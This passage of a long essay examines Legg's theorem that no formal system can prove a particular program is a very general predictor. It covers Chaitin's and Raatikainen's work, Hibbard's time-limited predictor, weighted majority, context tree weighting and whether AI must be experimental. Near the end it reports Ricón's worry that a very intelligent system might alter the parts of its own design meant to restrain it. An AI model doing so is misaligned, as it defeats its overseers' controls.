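Even for Chaitin's limit, a small machine whose halting F cannot decide does not automatically provide a ceiling on the complexity F can prove. To prove that a string s has a complexity above N, F has to rule out every program of up to N bits as a way of printing s. *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) concludes that the smallest program that never halts, but that F cannot prove never halts, fixes the true limit. The argument has a gap, because F can sometimes rule out a program without knowing whether it halts. For example, if the program is designed to wipe its tape before halting, F can prove that it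 never prints s, for any s that isn't blank.

The records are also only upper bounds on the size of the smallest undecided machine. According to BusyBeaverWiki, that machine has between 6 and 215 states. The lower bound is 6 because researchers have settled every machine with up to five states. Aaronson conjectures that 20 states are enough for ZF. A 6-state machine takes about 58 bits in the same conversion and a 20-state machine about 256, so the smallest undecided machine could be far smaller than the current record.

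The true m is uncertain in the same way. A search program proves that some value of m is large enough, but not that it is the smallest. Raatikainen stresses this distinction for Chaitin's constant and argues that no general method could always compute the smallest value, since such a method would solve the halting problem. Between 2016 and 2026, better programming lowered the record from 7,910 states to 215, while the axioms of set theory stayed the same.

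### Whether the constant measures anything

Chaitin took his constant to show that a system cannot prove an object to be more complex than the system itself, and therefore that the complexity of the axioms measures how much the system can prove. In 1989 the logician Michiel van Lambalgen objected that "Chaitin's mathematics does not support his philosophical conclusions" and that the complexity of the axioms is a poor measure of information (quoted in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, 2023).

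Raatikainen sharpened the objection with examples. A very long, irregular list of equations of the form n = n is an extremely complex set of axioms, yet the single axiom "everything is equal to itself" proves every equation in it. Similarly, adding thousands of complicated definitions to a weak system of arithmetic makes its axioms far more complex, but the definitions only abbreviate things the system could already express. The enlarged system proves no new facts in the original vocabulary, and its limit stays the same.

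The small Turing machines illustrate the same point with systems that people actually use. Matthew House adapted Wade's 432-state machine for ZF to Peano arithmetic, which took 372 states, and to ZFC plus a powerful axiom about very large infinite sets, which took 493. The larger of House's machines takes about 3,000 more bits to describe than the smaller, although the two systems differ enormously in what they can prove.

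This criticism weakens Legg's argument much less than Chaitin's, because Legg never uses m to measure the strength of F. He needs only the fact that m cannot be large if F and its proof searcher fit into a short program. In a mailing-list post titled *Re: Chaitin*, Raatikainen considered a similar fallback, that the complexity of the axioms might at least give an upper bound on strength. He thought "perhaps something like this holds" but doubted that it was interesting, and worried that talk of upper bounds would suggest a correlation that doesn't exist.

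The upper bound is interesting for Legg's purpose because a strong system can have short axioms. ZFC is very strong but short, so its m is small on any machine that can express it briefly. If strong systems needed enormous axioms, a mathematician could hope that a strong enough system in everyday use had an enormous m.

### Modest on which machine?

The other half of the criticism is about coding, and it does apply to Legg. Raatikainen shows that a suitable choice of machine can make Chaitin's constant zero or arbitrarily large.

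To get a limit of zero, he starts with a numbered list of all programs and measures a number's complexity by the position of the first program that prints it. He then moves one program to position zero. This program searches for a proof in F that some number has a complexity above zero in the rearranged list, and prints the number if it finds one. If it did, the number would have complexity zero, because the program at position zero prints it, and F would have proved something false. A sound F therefore proves no such statement. If F is ZFC, the limit on this list is zero for ZFC and for every weaker sound system. Solovay (1999), in *A version of Ω for which ZFC can not predict a single bit*, did something similar for the halting probability, the chance that a program generated by coin tosses halts. On Chaitin's LISP machine, a system of complexity N can determine at most N + 15,328 bits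 of this number. Solovay constructed a universal machine for which ZFC cannot determine any.

Legg's m can be changed just as easily by changing the machine. A machine with the ZFC search built in as a single instruction would make b tiny, and if b and c totaled 10 bits, the contradiction would begin at n = 20. m can also be made much larger. If an ordinary machine is modified to print nothing unless the program starts with a million zeros, no sequence has a complexity of a million or less. C_n is then empty for every n up to a million, so every predictor is trivially in P_n, and F can easily prove it. On this machine, m is at least a million.

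Nobody would choose either machine in practice, but no formal definition of "reasonable" excludes them. Raatikainen admits that his codings are bizarre but denies that any coding is the natural one.

However, m can differ only by a limited amount between two given machines. Suppose the second machine can imitate the first with an interpreter of length a bits. Every sequence of complexity at most n on the first machine then has complexity at most n + a on the second. A predictor that learns everything up to level n + a on the second machine therefore learns everything up to level n on the first, and any F with enough arithmetic can prove this. So if F could prove membership at level n + a on the second machine, it could also prove membership at level n on the first. Therefore, m on the second machine exceeds m on the first by at most a.

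If m is 5,000 on one machine and another can imitate it with a 3,000-bit interpreter, m on the other is at most 8,000. The exact figure in Legg's "order of 1000" therefore means little. But if m is modest on one machine, it is also modest on another, as long as each can imitate the other with a short program. Common programming languages can imitate small, simple machines with programs only kilobytes long. The machine that requires a million zeros can have such a large m because it cannot imitate anything with a program shorter than a million bits.

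### Real programs and trained models

Most software is far larger than any of these estimates of m. Baez cites a 2009 program of under 4 kilobytes that generates an animated film of an alien planet. Four kilobytes is 32,768 bits, more than thirty times Legg's figure. A neural network with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 billion bits, and many models are larger.

File size gives only an upper bound on complexity. If a training run is exactly repeatable, the training code, the data and the random seed are enough to regenerate the network. A network that learns a game only by playing against itself uses no outside data, so its complexity is at most that of the training program and the seed, plus a constant, even if its parameters fill gigabytes.

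Even a program whose complexity really is above m need not be in P_n, because complexity does not guarantee predictive power.

Many language models fail on some simple sequences because they base each prediction on a window of recent text with a fixed maximum length. Consider the sequence 101001000100001…, in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last. Once the runs are longer than the window, the window repeatedly contains only zeros, and the next bit is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1. A deterministic model with no other memory makes the same prediction every time, so it errs infinitely often, however many parameters it has. In most languages, a loop of a few hundred bits prints this sequence. If complexity is measured in such a language, the model is not in P_n once n reaches a few hundred, which is below even Legg's estimate of m.

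## What can still be proved about powerful predictors

Legg's theorem shows that F cannot prove that any particular program is in P_n once n is above m. Several weaker statements about general predictors have ordinary proofs, and some are close to the statement that F cannot prove.

### One program on a finite list

The weakest of these statements is that P_n has members. Peano arithmetic proves this for every n in a single theorem, because the construction from h works the same way at every level. The theorem therefore covers even n = 1,000,000, which is far above every estimate of m given so far.

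F also proves the stronger statement that at least one program on the finite list of candidates mentioned earlier is in P_n, even when n is above m and F cannot prove this of any particular program. The list has one candidate for each possible value of h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever.

This can happen because the proof assumes only that each program either prints for ever or doesn't, without determining which ones do. Constructive arithmetic drops the general assumption that every statement is either true or false, and it proves "A or B" only if it also proves A or proves B. All of its theorems are also theorems of Peano arithmetic. So for n above Peano arithmetic's threshold, constructive arithmetic cannot prove the long "or" statement, because it would then prove that a particular program is in P_n, which Peano arithmetic cannot do.

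### Why the list does not give a predictor

The earlier example with four programs shows what goes wrong if we merge the list into one program that runs all the candidates and learns from their results which one to follow. A prints 0000…, B prints 0101…, C prints 0111…, and D prints 0110 and then nothing more, so the right value of h is 3. Suppose A and B are always the two fastest, and a candidate outputs 0 when nothing fits.

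The candidate with the value 2 always makes a prediction, but it uses only A and B. On the sequence 0111… it predicts 0 every time, so it gets every bit after the first wrong. The candidate with the value 4 waits for all four programs, so it makes four predictions and then gets stuck because D never outputs a fifth bit.

In general, a candidate whose value is too small always answers, but it may ignore a slow program that it needs. If the value is too large, the candidate eventually stops answering, so it isn't a predictor.

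A merged program that waits for every candidate therefore never finishes. If it takes the first answer instead, it gets the answer from the smallest values, because waiting for fewer programs never takes longer. If it sets a time limit, it may cut off the right candidate, because that candidate can be arbitrarily slow.

No cleverer way of merging the answers would help, because the merged program would still need only the number n and some fixed code. For large n, this makes it too short to be in P_n.

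### A short predictor for sequences within a time limit

The number h tells the predictor when to stop waiting. A fixed time limit can do the same job, at the price of missing some slow sequences. Legg used this idea in his Lemma 6.2:

**There is one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, prints the kth bit in fewer than 2^k steps.**

The step count begins when the program starts running. The lemma sets no limit on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. For example, the predictor learns every sequence that repeats a block of random bits, however long the block, because a program that contains the block can print the sequence quickly.

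After receiving k bits, the predictor does the following:

1. It runs every program of at most k bits for 2^(k+1) steps each.
2. It keeps the outputs that are at least k + 1 bits long and begin with the k bits received.
3. It takes the output whose program comes first in a fixed order, with shorter programs before longer ones, and predicts the next bit of that output.
4. If no output is left, it predicts 1.

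Each prediction takes a finite amount of work with a known upper limit, so F can easily prove that the program always answers.

To see why the predictor learns the sequence, suppose q is a program that prints the true sequence and meets the time limit on every bit after the rth. Once k is at least r and at least the length of q, the predictor runs q every time, and q's output always passes step 2. From then on, the predictor can err only by following a program that comes before q in the order. When such a program causes an error, its output disagrees with the true sequence, so step 2 excludes it from every later round. Each earlier program can therefore cause at most one error. If q is L bits long, at most 2^(L+1) − 2 programs come before it, so the errors eventually stop.

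This way of counting follows Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008), which sets out the convergence argument in more detail than Legg did. Legg wrote that the predictor must eventually settle on q. This is not quite right, because an earlier program might print the same sequence but sometimes miss the time limit, and the predictor could then switch between the two forever. The predictions would still be correct, since both programs give the correct bit.

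Ordinary mathematics can prove all of this, even though the predictor covers sequences of unlimited complexity. Chaitin's theorem does not rule out such a proof, because the predictor is a short program with the property in question.

### What the time limit leaves out

Since the predictor is short, it cannot be in P_n for large n, and it fails on its own diagonal sequence. That sequence is simple in Kolmogorov's sense but very slow to compute. To find its eleventh bit, the recipe runs the predictor on the first ten, which can mean running 2,047 programs for 2,048 steps each, or about 4.2 million steps in total. The time limit allows fewer than 2,048 steps for that bit. The lemma also proves that no faster program can stay within the limit from some point on, because the predictor would then have to learn a sequence on which it is always wrong, a contradiction.

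Hibbard extended the lemma to a game in which the sequence can react to the predictions. At each step, a program called an evader receives the predictor's past guesses and outputs the next bit, and it wins the round if the predictor guesses that bit wrong. If all the evaders keep within a known time limit, a predictor with enough computing time can simulate every one of them, and it eventually guesses every bit correctly, whichever evader it faces. If the evader has the advantage in computing time instead, it eventually wins every round. Hibbard calls the game a "computational resources arms race". The diagonal sequence is the case in which the evader has more computing time.

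Legg notes that a faster-growing computable function, such as 2^(2^k), would work as well as the limit of 2^k steps, and Hibbard states the lemma for any increasing computable function f. A faster-growing f lets the predictor run its programs for longer and so learn more sequences, but no choice of f lets it learn every computable sequence.

Because C_n is finite, some computable function f eventually exceeds the time needed to compute each sequence in it, and the search with time limit f is in P_n. By the lower bound, for large n the description of such an f must contain almost n bits of information. For many particular functions f, F can prove that the search learns every sequence that can be computed within the limit, but for n above m it cannot prove of any particular f that the limit is long enough for all of C_n.

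The difficulty therefore comes entirely from sequences that take an enormous amount of computation to produce. Legg also concluded this, writing that sequences which only complex predictors can learn are "practically impossible to compute".

### Whether such sequences occur in the physical world

Hibbard argued that these sequences never occur in practice. He relied on physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can have performed no more than 10^120 elementary operations in its history. 2^k passes 10^120 at k = 399, so if Lloyd is right, no physical process so far can have spent 2^k operations on the kth bit of a sequence for any k above about 400. Hibbard concluded that Legg's short predictor "can learn to predict any sequence that can be generated in our universe" and can reasonably be called elegant and universal.

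Lloyd's figure covers only the past, while the lemma is about infinite sequences. This gap is minor, because a process that prints bits at a steady rate could break the limit forever only if its total number of operations kept growing at least as fast as a quantity that doubles with every bit. Randomness is a more important exception. If some physical processes are truly random, no program prints their results, and the lemma doesn't apply to them. Hibbard acknowledges this in his game, where an opponent that chooses its bits at random wins half the rounds against any predictor.

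He also concedes that nobody could run the predictor, because it needs more computing time than the universe can provide. If every program used its full allowance, one prediction from k bits would take about 2^(2k+2) steps, or about 10^241 at k = 400. Lloyd's estimate of 10^120 operations for the universe would not be enough for one prediction from 199 bits.

The definition of learning also weakens this positive result, because it allows any finite number of errors. The same allowance made Legg's negative results stronger. If the shortest program for a sequence is 1,000 bits long, the argument above allows up to about 2 × 10^301 errors, so a predictor could be wrong about every bit that anyone will ever see and still count as learning the sequence.

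Hibbard leaves open whether a predictor efficient enough to run in our universe could learn every sequence that can arise in it. If the question is taken literally, the answer seems to be no. A computer that can run a predictor can also generate its diagonal sequence with hardly any extra computation. So for every predictor that someone could run, someone could generate a sequence that it never learns.

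In 2006, two years before Hibbard's paper, Legg considered restricting the sequences. He pointed out that if the program generating the sequence has a time limit and the predictor has none, a short predictor can learn every such sequence, and prediction in the limit becomes trivial. A limit on memory has the same effect. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one and repeat its output from then on. The simple predictor for repeating blocks can learn any sequence generated this way.

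Restricting only the predictor doesn't help either, because the negative results still cover the predictors that remain. Legg thought that the only reasonable way forward was to restrict both the predictors and the sequences, and to ask how quickly a predictor learns. He expected this to be much harder to analyse. Hibbard's argument shows that Legg's theorem depends on sequences with no known physical counterpart, but it doesn't prove anything about a predictor that a person could use.

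### Weighted majority

Some practical methods have proven guarantees, but these compare the method with a set of alternatives and don't show that it will learn every sequence up to some complexity.

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) studies how to combine a pool of predictors when nobody knows which of them is good. Every predictor starts with a weight of 1. At each step, the algorithm adds up the weights of the predictors that guess 0 and of those that guess 1, then makes the guess with the larger total. Whenever the algorithm is wrong, it multiplies the weight of every predictor that was wrong by a fixed factor below 1, such as one half.

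Suppose that there are N predictors in the pool and that the best of them makes E errors. The proof of the guarantee needs only a few lines:

1. The total weight starts at N.
2. When the algorithm errs, the predictors that were wrong hold at least half of the total weight. Halving their weights leaves at most three quarters of the total. After M errors by the algorithm, the total is at most N × (3/4)^M.
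3. The best predictor loses half its weight at most E times, so it still has a weight of at least (1/2)^E.
4. One predictor's weight cannot exceed the total, so (1/2)^E ≤ N × (3/4)^M. Solving for M gives **M ≤ 2.41 × (E + log₂ N)**.

If the best of 1,000 predictors makes 20 errors in a million predictions, the algorithm makes at most 72. This bound holds for every sequence, including one an opponent chose to make the algorithm fail, because the proof doesn't depend on where the bits come from.

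F can prove this guarantee because it only limits how much worse the algorithm can be than the best predictor in the pool, and doesn't require any of the predictors to be good. If the best of the 1,000 makes 400,000 errors in a million predictions, the bound is about 964,000 errors, which is much worse than tossing a coin. Littlestone and Warmuth also give a randomised version whose expected long-run error rate can come as close as the user likes to that of the best predictor, but this guarantee still depends on how good that predictor is.

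The algorithm also shows why the finite list of candidates for P_n is hard to use. If a predictor in the pool learns a sequence, its number of errors E is finite, so M is finite too and the algorithm also learns the sequence. Suppose F could prove that every program on a finite list always answers and that at least one of them is in P_n. F could then prove that the weighted majority of the list is in P_n, which Legg's theorem rules out for n above m. So for these n, if F proves that a finite list contains a member of P_n, it cannot also prove that every program on the list always answers.

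Weighted voting can also greatly reduce the number of errors allowed by Lemma 6.2. Littlestone and Warmuth adapted a method of Barzdin and Freivalds to infinite pools of predictors. If the ith predictor in the pool makes E errors, their algorithm makes at most a constant times (log i + E). One such pool uses Legg's time limit. It has a predictor for each program, which runs the program for 2^(k+1) steps and outputs its next bit, or 0 if the program hasn't printed that bit in time, so every predictor always answers. If a 1,000-bit program prints the true sequence and always meets the limit, log₂ i is below 1,001, so the algorithm makes at most a constant times about a thousand errors. Following the first program that fits could allow 2 × 10^301 errors. Weighted voting over this pool would still take far too long to run in practice.

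Legg and colleagues compare such bounds with those for *Bayesian* learners, which give each hypothesis about the source of the data a starting weight and adjust the weights as data comes in. If the true source is among the hypotheses and has a starting weight of 1/1,000, the learner's total expected error over an unlimited future is at most 6.9 on a standard measure of the distance between predicted and true probabilities. This strong guarantee depends on the true source being among the hypotheses, and the learner can fail badly when it isn't. The guarantees for pools of predictors don't need this assumption.

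### Context tree weighting

*The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) proved a guarantee for a probabilistic predictor. It compares the predictor with *tree sources*, in which the probability of the next bit depends on at most the last D bits, for some fixed D. One example source has three contexts. The next bit is 1 with probability 0.1 if the last bit was 1, 0.3 if the last two bits were 10, and 0.5 if they were 00.

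The method counts how often 0 and 1 have followed each possible context of up to D bits. It then averages the forecasts of all tree structures up to that depth, giving simpler ones more weight. There are 458,330 such structures at D = 5, but the method avoids going through them one by one by computing the average from the bottom of the tree upwards. For a fixed D, its time and memory grow only in proportion to the length of the data.

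Willems and his co-authors state the guarantee in terms of data compression, which is closely tied to prediction because better forecasts give shorter files. If a forecaster gives probability P to the bit that comes next, an ideal code uses log₂(1/P) bits to record it. A certain and correct forecast adds nothing to the file, and a forecast of 50 per cent adds one bit.

Take any tree source with s contexts and any sequence of T bits, where T is at least s. The method's file is longer than the ideal file for that source by less than

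**(bits to describe the tree) + s × (½ log₂(T/s) + 1) + 2.**

The middle term is the number of extra bits needed because the probability in each context is unknown, and the final 2 bits come from the coding procedure. With D = 3, describing the tree in the example takes 5 bits. For a sequence of a million bits, the total is about 37.5 bits. The method therefore does almost as well as someone who knew the tree and all three probabilities from the start.

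Willems and colleagues prove this for every sequence and every tree source with at most D bits of memory, whether or not that source produced the data. As with weighted majority, the proof does not require showing that any source in the class fits the data well. The method is also a short program, so Chaitin's theorem does not prevent this proof either.

The guarantee is modest when no tree source fits the sequence. On the earlier sequence 101001000100001…, where the runs of zeros keep getting longer, the method with D = 3 soon predicts 0 after every three zeros in a row, so it misses almost every later 1, making about 1,400 errors in the first million bits. The bound still holds because no tree source with three bits of memory can reliably predict those 1s either.

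## The argument from unprovability to experiment

With guarantees like these, a designer knows something about a predictor before anyone runs it. Legg nevertheless concluded that work on very general predictors would have to rely on experiment. He stated this conclusion in a milder and a stronger form, and only the stronger form depends on his theorem.

### Two versions of the claim

The milder form of the claim appears just before the theorem in the June 2006 version of the paper. Legg first shows that powerful predictors must be complex, then argues that the theories behind them will also be complex and so very hard to analyse. He concludes that, at some point, developing very general prediction algorithms must become "mainly an experimental endeavour". This is a practical claim about difficulty, and "mainly" leaves some room for theory.

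He then introduces the theorem as an even stronger result, saying it shows that above a certain complexity it is "impossible to find any of these algorithms using mathematics". The introduction to a revised version, which Hibbard cites with the date 19 October 2006, argues that because prediction is so fundamental to intelligence, the development of powerful AI algorithms beyond a moderate level of complexity "can only be an experimental science". This version replaces "mainly" with "only", extends the claim to artificial intelligence in general, and bases it on the impossibility of a proof rather than the difficulty of the theory.

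The abstract in the conference proceedings is just as broad but more cautious. Legg writes there that the result limits the power of mathematics to study prediction algorithms "and indeed intelligent systems in general". He dropped the stronger wording in his later work. Legg and colleagues wrote "mainly" again in January 2008, and Legg also used it in his thesis chapter on the theorem.

### Does complexity make a theory hard to analyse?

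The milder claim assumes that a complex predictor is also hard to understand, but Legg's own construction is a counterexample. He built a predictor from h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. The predictor is extremely complex when n is large, but almost all of its complexity is in h. The rest can be described in a paragraph, and a reader can follow exactly why the predictor works if h is correct.

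Short programs can also be very hard to analyse. The 215-state Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory takes only about 4,200 bits to describe, yet set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that the machine runs for ever. So a program's Kolmogorov complexity is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyse.

In Legg's defence, the predictor built from h has an unusually simple structure. A useful program with a million bits of complexity would probably have them spread over many interacting parts, so nobody could set them aside as a single unknown number. This is plausible, but it is a guess about the programs people will actually build. The lower bound on complexity doesn't settle it, because it sets a minimum for the information in a predictor in P_n but doesn't determine how that information is arranged.

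### Ricón's accidental superintelligence

In 2016 José Luis Ricón used Legg's thesis to make a prediction on his blog, Nintil. He wrote that, according to Legg's proof, AI algorithms powerful enough to be of interest "cannot be proven to work". From this he inferred that the first superintelligence, an AI with greater than human intelligence, would probably "appear serendipitously, and not because of careful design". He imagined somebody experimenting with advanced machine-learning code, or trying to build a practical version of AIXI, and unexpectedly ending up with a superintelligence. (AIXI is a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, Legg's thesis supervisor, designed by combining Solomonoff induction with a rule for choosing actions. No computer can run it exactly.)

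Ricón also made a historical argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. He wrote that the Industrial Revolution began with tinkering, without much input from science. His claim was that people rarely prove a technology will work before they build it, not that trial and error can achieve anything. This supports Legg's milder claim, though one historical case is weak evidence about a technology as different as AI.

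The step from "unprovable" to "serendipitous" is weak, because experiments are usually deliberate. Suppose a team trains a hundred programs to predict text, measures each one and keeps the best. The team has no proof that the winner predicts well, but it was looking for a good predictor and knew how to recognise one. So even if Legg's stronger claim were true, superintelligence would not necessarily arrive by accident.

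Ricón didn't put much weight on the theorem. When a commenter questioned the argument, he replied that he had cited the proof partly to get people to read the thesis and partly as an analogy. His post was mainly about whether anyone could prove that an AI is friendly to people. He later added a note that he had become more optimistic about friendly AI.

### The stronger argument, step by step

Legg never set out the argument behind "can only be an experimental science" as a list of premises. To reach that conclusion from the theorem, it needs something like the following:

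1. A generally intelligent system needs a predictor that belongs to P_n for some n above the threshold m.
2. To find such a predictor by mathematics, someone has to prove in F that a particular program is in P_n.
3. F contains no such proof.
4. Whatever mathematics cannot find, people have to find by experiment.

If all four are true, people can develop general intelligence only by experiment. Legg proved the third, which holds for every consistent F with enough arithmetic. However, mathematicians can add axioms to F, so a statement with no proof in one system may have a proof in another. The other three are not theorems, and each is open to serious doubt.

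### Does general intelligence require a predictor in P_n?

A predictor in P_n must learn *every* sequence in C_n, including those that take an enormous amount of computation to produce. Hibbard attributed the whole difficulty to those sequences. Nobody has shown that any person or AI system can learn every sequence in C_n for n = 1,000, and there is good reason to think none can.

Every real computer has a fixed amount of memory, and so does a person without pen and paper. No machine with fixed memory can learn the sequence 101001000100001…, in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states, so in a long enough run of zeros it must return to an earlier state, and its guesses then repeat in a cycle until the run ends. If it doesn't guess the 1 that ends the run, it makes an error there. If it does, it also guessed 1 one cycle earlier,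 where the right answer was 0. It therefore makes at least one error in every long run. Since a program of a few hundred bits can print this sequence, no machine with fixed memory satisfies the condition for P_n once n reaches a few hundred.

A defender could reply that P_n is a set of programs, and that a program can have unlimited memory even if no machine does. The question would then be what a person or an AI system could learn with endless time and paper. A person with both could easily learn the sequence 101001000100001…, but to learn everything in C_n they would also need close to n bits of the right information, which the sequences themselves do not supply. Human brains store far more than 1,000 bits, but there is no evidence that they contain the right ones.

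Legg's definition of intelligence doesn't require membership of P_n either. He and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by the rewards it earns, averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones. An environment with a complexity of K bits has a weight of 2^(−K). If an agent fails completely in one 1,000-bit environment, it loses at most about 10^(−301) on a scale where no score exceeds 1. A single failure like this can keep a program out of P_n, but it makes practically no difference to the average.

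A more general result also supports judging a predictor by the sequences it will actually meet. Zhu and Kinzel, in *Anti-Predictable Sequences* (1998), showed that if a predictor does better than chance on one sequence, it does worse than chance by the same margin on another that is no more complicated. For example, a program that always outputs 0 is right 90 per cent of the time on a sequence with a 1 in every tenth place, but only 10 per cent of the time if the 0s and 1s are swapped. They concluded that any predictor that performs well must rely on an assumption, usually unstated, about which problems are likely. If so, a system may be very good at the problems of our world because it is badly suited to others.

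The best defence of the premise is to take the word "general" literally. If a system is not in P_1000, some program of at most 125 bytes prints a sequence that the system will never learn to predict. That seems like a serious gap in a general intelligence.

This defence is stronger than it may look, because lowering the standard of accuracy does not avoid the theorem. Suppose we require only that the predictor get at least one bit right on every sequence in C_n. Such a predictor still gets every bit of its own diagonal sequence wrong, so that sequence must lie outside C_n, and the predictor's complexity must again be above n − c. As before, F cannot prove that any particular program meets the requirement once n is high enough.

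So the theorem depends much more on the word "every" than on the definition of learning. Avoiding it requires restricting the sequences, for example to those that a program can compute within a known time limit. Legg's short predictor from Lemma 6.2 learns those sequences. The first premise is therefore reasonable for someone who wants a system that learns every simple sequence. It is much less convincing as a description of human intelligence, or of an AI that matches it.

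### From predictors to agents

Legg's theorem is about programs that predict bits, but most people would expect an intelligent system to act. Legg therefore tries to extend the theorem to reinforcement learning, in which an agent has to predict which actions will earn rewards. He concludes that very powerful reinforcement learners must be complex and that extremely powerful ones cannot be discovered mathematically. He gives no separate theorem for this and doesn't define "extremely powerful". The 2008 report with Poland and Zeugmann leaves the extension out.

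The idea does work for the guessing game described earlier, in which an agent earns a reward for each correct guess at the next bit of a hidden sequence. Any agent for this game can be turned into a predictor:

1. The predictor receives the first k bits of a sequence.
2. It simulates k rounds of the game with these bits as the correct answers, and shows the agent the result of each round.
3. It lets the agent choose a bit for the next round and outputs that bit as its prediction.

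If the agent eventually earns every reward for every hidden sequence in C_n, this predictor is in P_n, so the theorem applies to the agent too. This holds whether or not the agent has a separate part that makes predictions, because its actions in the game serve as predictions.

The extension is harder to state for environments in general, because in some of them a first mistake can never be undone. In one environment, for example, an agent must choose between two doors. Behind the left door it earns a reward at every step, behind the right door it never earns anything, and it cannot go back. A second environment is the same with the doors swapped. Both environments are very simple, and the agent cannot tell which one it is in before it chooses. An agent that always makes the same first choice fails in one of them, and an agent that chooses at random risks failing in each. If "extremely powerful"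 meant succeeding in every simple environment, no such agent would exist to be discovered, by mathematics or by experiment.

Legg's conclusion must therefore be restricted to environments in which an agent can recover from its mistakes. The guessing game is one of these, since a wrong guess loses the agent only one reward. With this restriction, the theorem also applies to agents that eventually succeed in every environment up to a given complexity.

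The argument does not carry over to agents with a narrower task. Suppose an environment has ten buttons, and each button always gives its own fixed whole number of points. An agent that presses every button once and then keeps pressing the one that gave the most will succeed in all such environments, and this is easy to prove in F. The point values could be huge numbers of any complexity. The agent still has to make predictions, but only very easy ones. Legg is right that learning to earn rewards involves prediction, but most tasks do not require an agent that can predict everything in C_n.

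### Finding a predictor and certifying it

Legg often treats finding a predictor in P_n as the same thing as certifying one. Finding one means producing a program that is in P_n, and certifying one means establishing that the program is in P_n. In the abstract of his thesis, Legg writes that the powerful algorithms "cannot be discovered due to Gödel incompleteness", and then, "in other words", that it is impossible to prove that any specific algorithm is one of them. The theorem supports only the claim about proof. Legg is more careful in a diagram caption, where he writes that the theorem limits how powerful an algorithm can be before its power becomes unprovable.

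A program can be in P_n without anyone knowing. If somebody writes out Legg's construction and happens to fill in the correct value of h, the resulting program is in P_n, and the lack of a proof doesn't change how it behaves. But a lucky guess is hardly a discovery, and it is very unlikely, since h has about 2 × 10^301 possible values at n = 1,000.

Anyone can obtain certain other abilities almost at will, even though F cannot certify them. One example, with n = 1,000,000, is the ability to get at least one bit right on every sequence in C_n. Suppose we toss a coin 1,000,021 times and record the results as a list of 0s and 1s. We then build a predictor that uses this list for its first 1,000,021 guesses, whatever bits it receives, and guesses 0 from then on. The only sequence that makes it wrong every time is the opposite of every bit on the list, followed by 1s for ever. The predictor therefore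 meets the requirement unless that sequence is in C_n.

A different sequence defeats each of the 2^1,000,021 possible lists, and C_n contains fewer than 2^1,000,001 sequences, so fewer than one list in a million fails. F can prove this, but it cannot prove that any particular list succeeds. One correct bit has no practical use, but the predictor shows that the second premise is not true of abilities in general. A mathematical argument gives almost complete confidence that the program works, without a proof about that particular program or a test of it.

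Mathematics can also lead to a good design without such overwhelming odds, as an example in Legg's thesis shows. In *temporal difference learning*, a standard method in reinforcement learning, a program estimates how much future reward each situation leads to, with distant rewards counting for less. After each step, it moves its estimate for the previous situation towards a new value calculated from the reward it just received and its estimate for the new situation. A number called the learning rate determines how far the estimate moves, and users normally have to tune it by hand.

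Legg used calculus to minimise the total squared error of the estimates, which gave him a rule that sets the learning rate automatically. He reports that the new method significantly outperformed the standard one in a number of experiments. The design came from theory, and the experiments showed how well it worked. Legg did not need to prove that the algorithm was in P_n, and such a short algorithm could not be in P_n for large n.

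Weaker proofs can help a designer choose between methods. Legg and colleagues compare the Bayesian learner described earlier, which averages the forecasts of all its hypotheses, with one that follows whichever single hypothesis currently has the most support. If the true source has a starting weight of 1/1,000, the total expected error is guaranteed to be at most 6.9 for the first learner and at most 21,000 for the second. The second limit is often too pessimistic, as they point out, but in some cases it cannot be improved. A designer who can use the averaging learner therefore has a reason to choose it, even before running either method.

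One defence of the second premise is that a person has not found something until they know they have found it. On this view, a design without a proof is a conjecture, however good it turns out to be. This is a fair use of the word "find", but it makes the premise less useful to Legg, because experimenters don't have a proof either, so by the same standard they would not have found a member of P_n.

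A stronger defence uses the lower bound on complexity and does not depend on proof. Suppose a mathematical method, precise enough for a computer to carry out, takes a number n and outputs a program meant to be in P_n. For large n, the method and n together can be described in too few bits to produce a member of P_n, as with the search program in Legg's proof. The method therefore fails, whether or not it also produces a proof.

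This supports Legg's phrase "impossible to find" better than the theorem itself does. The argument doesn't affect the coin-tossing example, because a million coin tosses add a million bits that were not in the method. But it is no reason to prefer experiment, since it applies equally to a short program that searches by trial and error and gets no information from outside.

### Between proof and trial

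The last premise assumes that people who lack a proof must turn to experiment, but they can also use arguments that fall short of a complete proof.

Some of these are *conditional* proofs, which establish that a program has some property if an assumption is true. A commenter on Ricón's post, jsevillamol, suggested that researchers could use them to get around Legg's theorem by assuming that a system is powerful and then proving something else about it, such as that it is safe.

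F can also prove conditional statements about prediction itself. For every number v, it can prove "if exactly v programs of at most n bits print for ever, then the predictor built with v is in P_n". These statements cover every candidate on the finite list. F lacks only a proof of which v is right, so the search comes down to a single unknown number. For large n this number is hopelessly hard to find, but knowing exactly what is missing is still very different from trying programs at random.

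An argument can give a degree of confidence without being a proof or an experiment. The same commenter pointed out that it seems reasonable to give a probability to a statement such as "the 3,000th digit of pi is 3" before calculating the digit. A natural value would be about one in ten, since there are ten possible digits and no known reason to favour any of them. The argument for the coin-tossed list is similar but better founded, because F can prove how rare the bad lists are.

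Engineers combine calculation with a margin for error. In Ricón's example, bridge engineers calculate the loads, multiply them by a factor such as 1.5 and design for the result. They do not prove that the bridge will never fall, or build bridges at random until one stays up. Ricón also wrote on Nintil that he doubted this would work for machine intelligence. He thought a comparable margin would be harder to achieve because a very intelligent system might change the parts of its own design that were meant to restrain it.

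The best defence of the last premise is that calculation, conditional prediction and rough estimates are all part of experimental science. Physicists use all three, and physics is still an experimental science because its claims finally have to agree with observation. If Legg meant "experimental" in this sense, theory can guide the design of an AI to any extent, as long as somebody eventually runs the system to see how well it performs. Few engineers would disagree, but the conclusion is then very close to the milder claim of June 2006. It also doesn't need a theorem about unprovability, because people test bridges and aircraft too.

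If "only" is meant to exclude design by theory, the argument fails, because the theorem rules out a proof in F of a predictor's power but doesn't restrict how the predictor is designed. Testing can't supply that proof either, since no finite run without errors can show that a predictor will never make another.

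## New axioms and the older case for experimental mathematics

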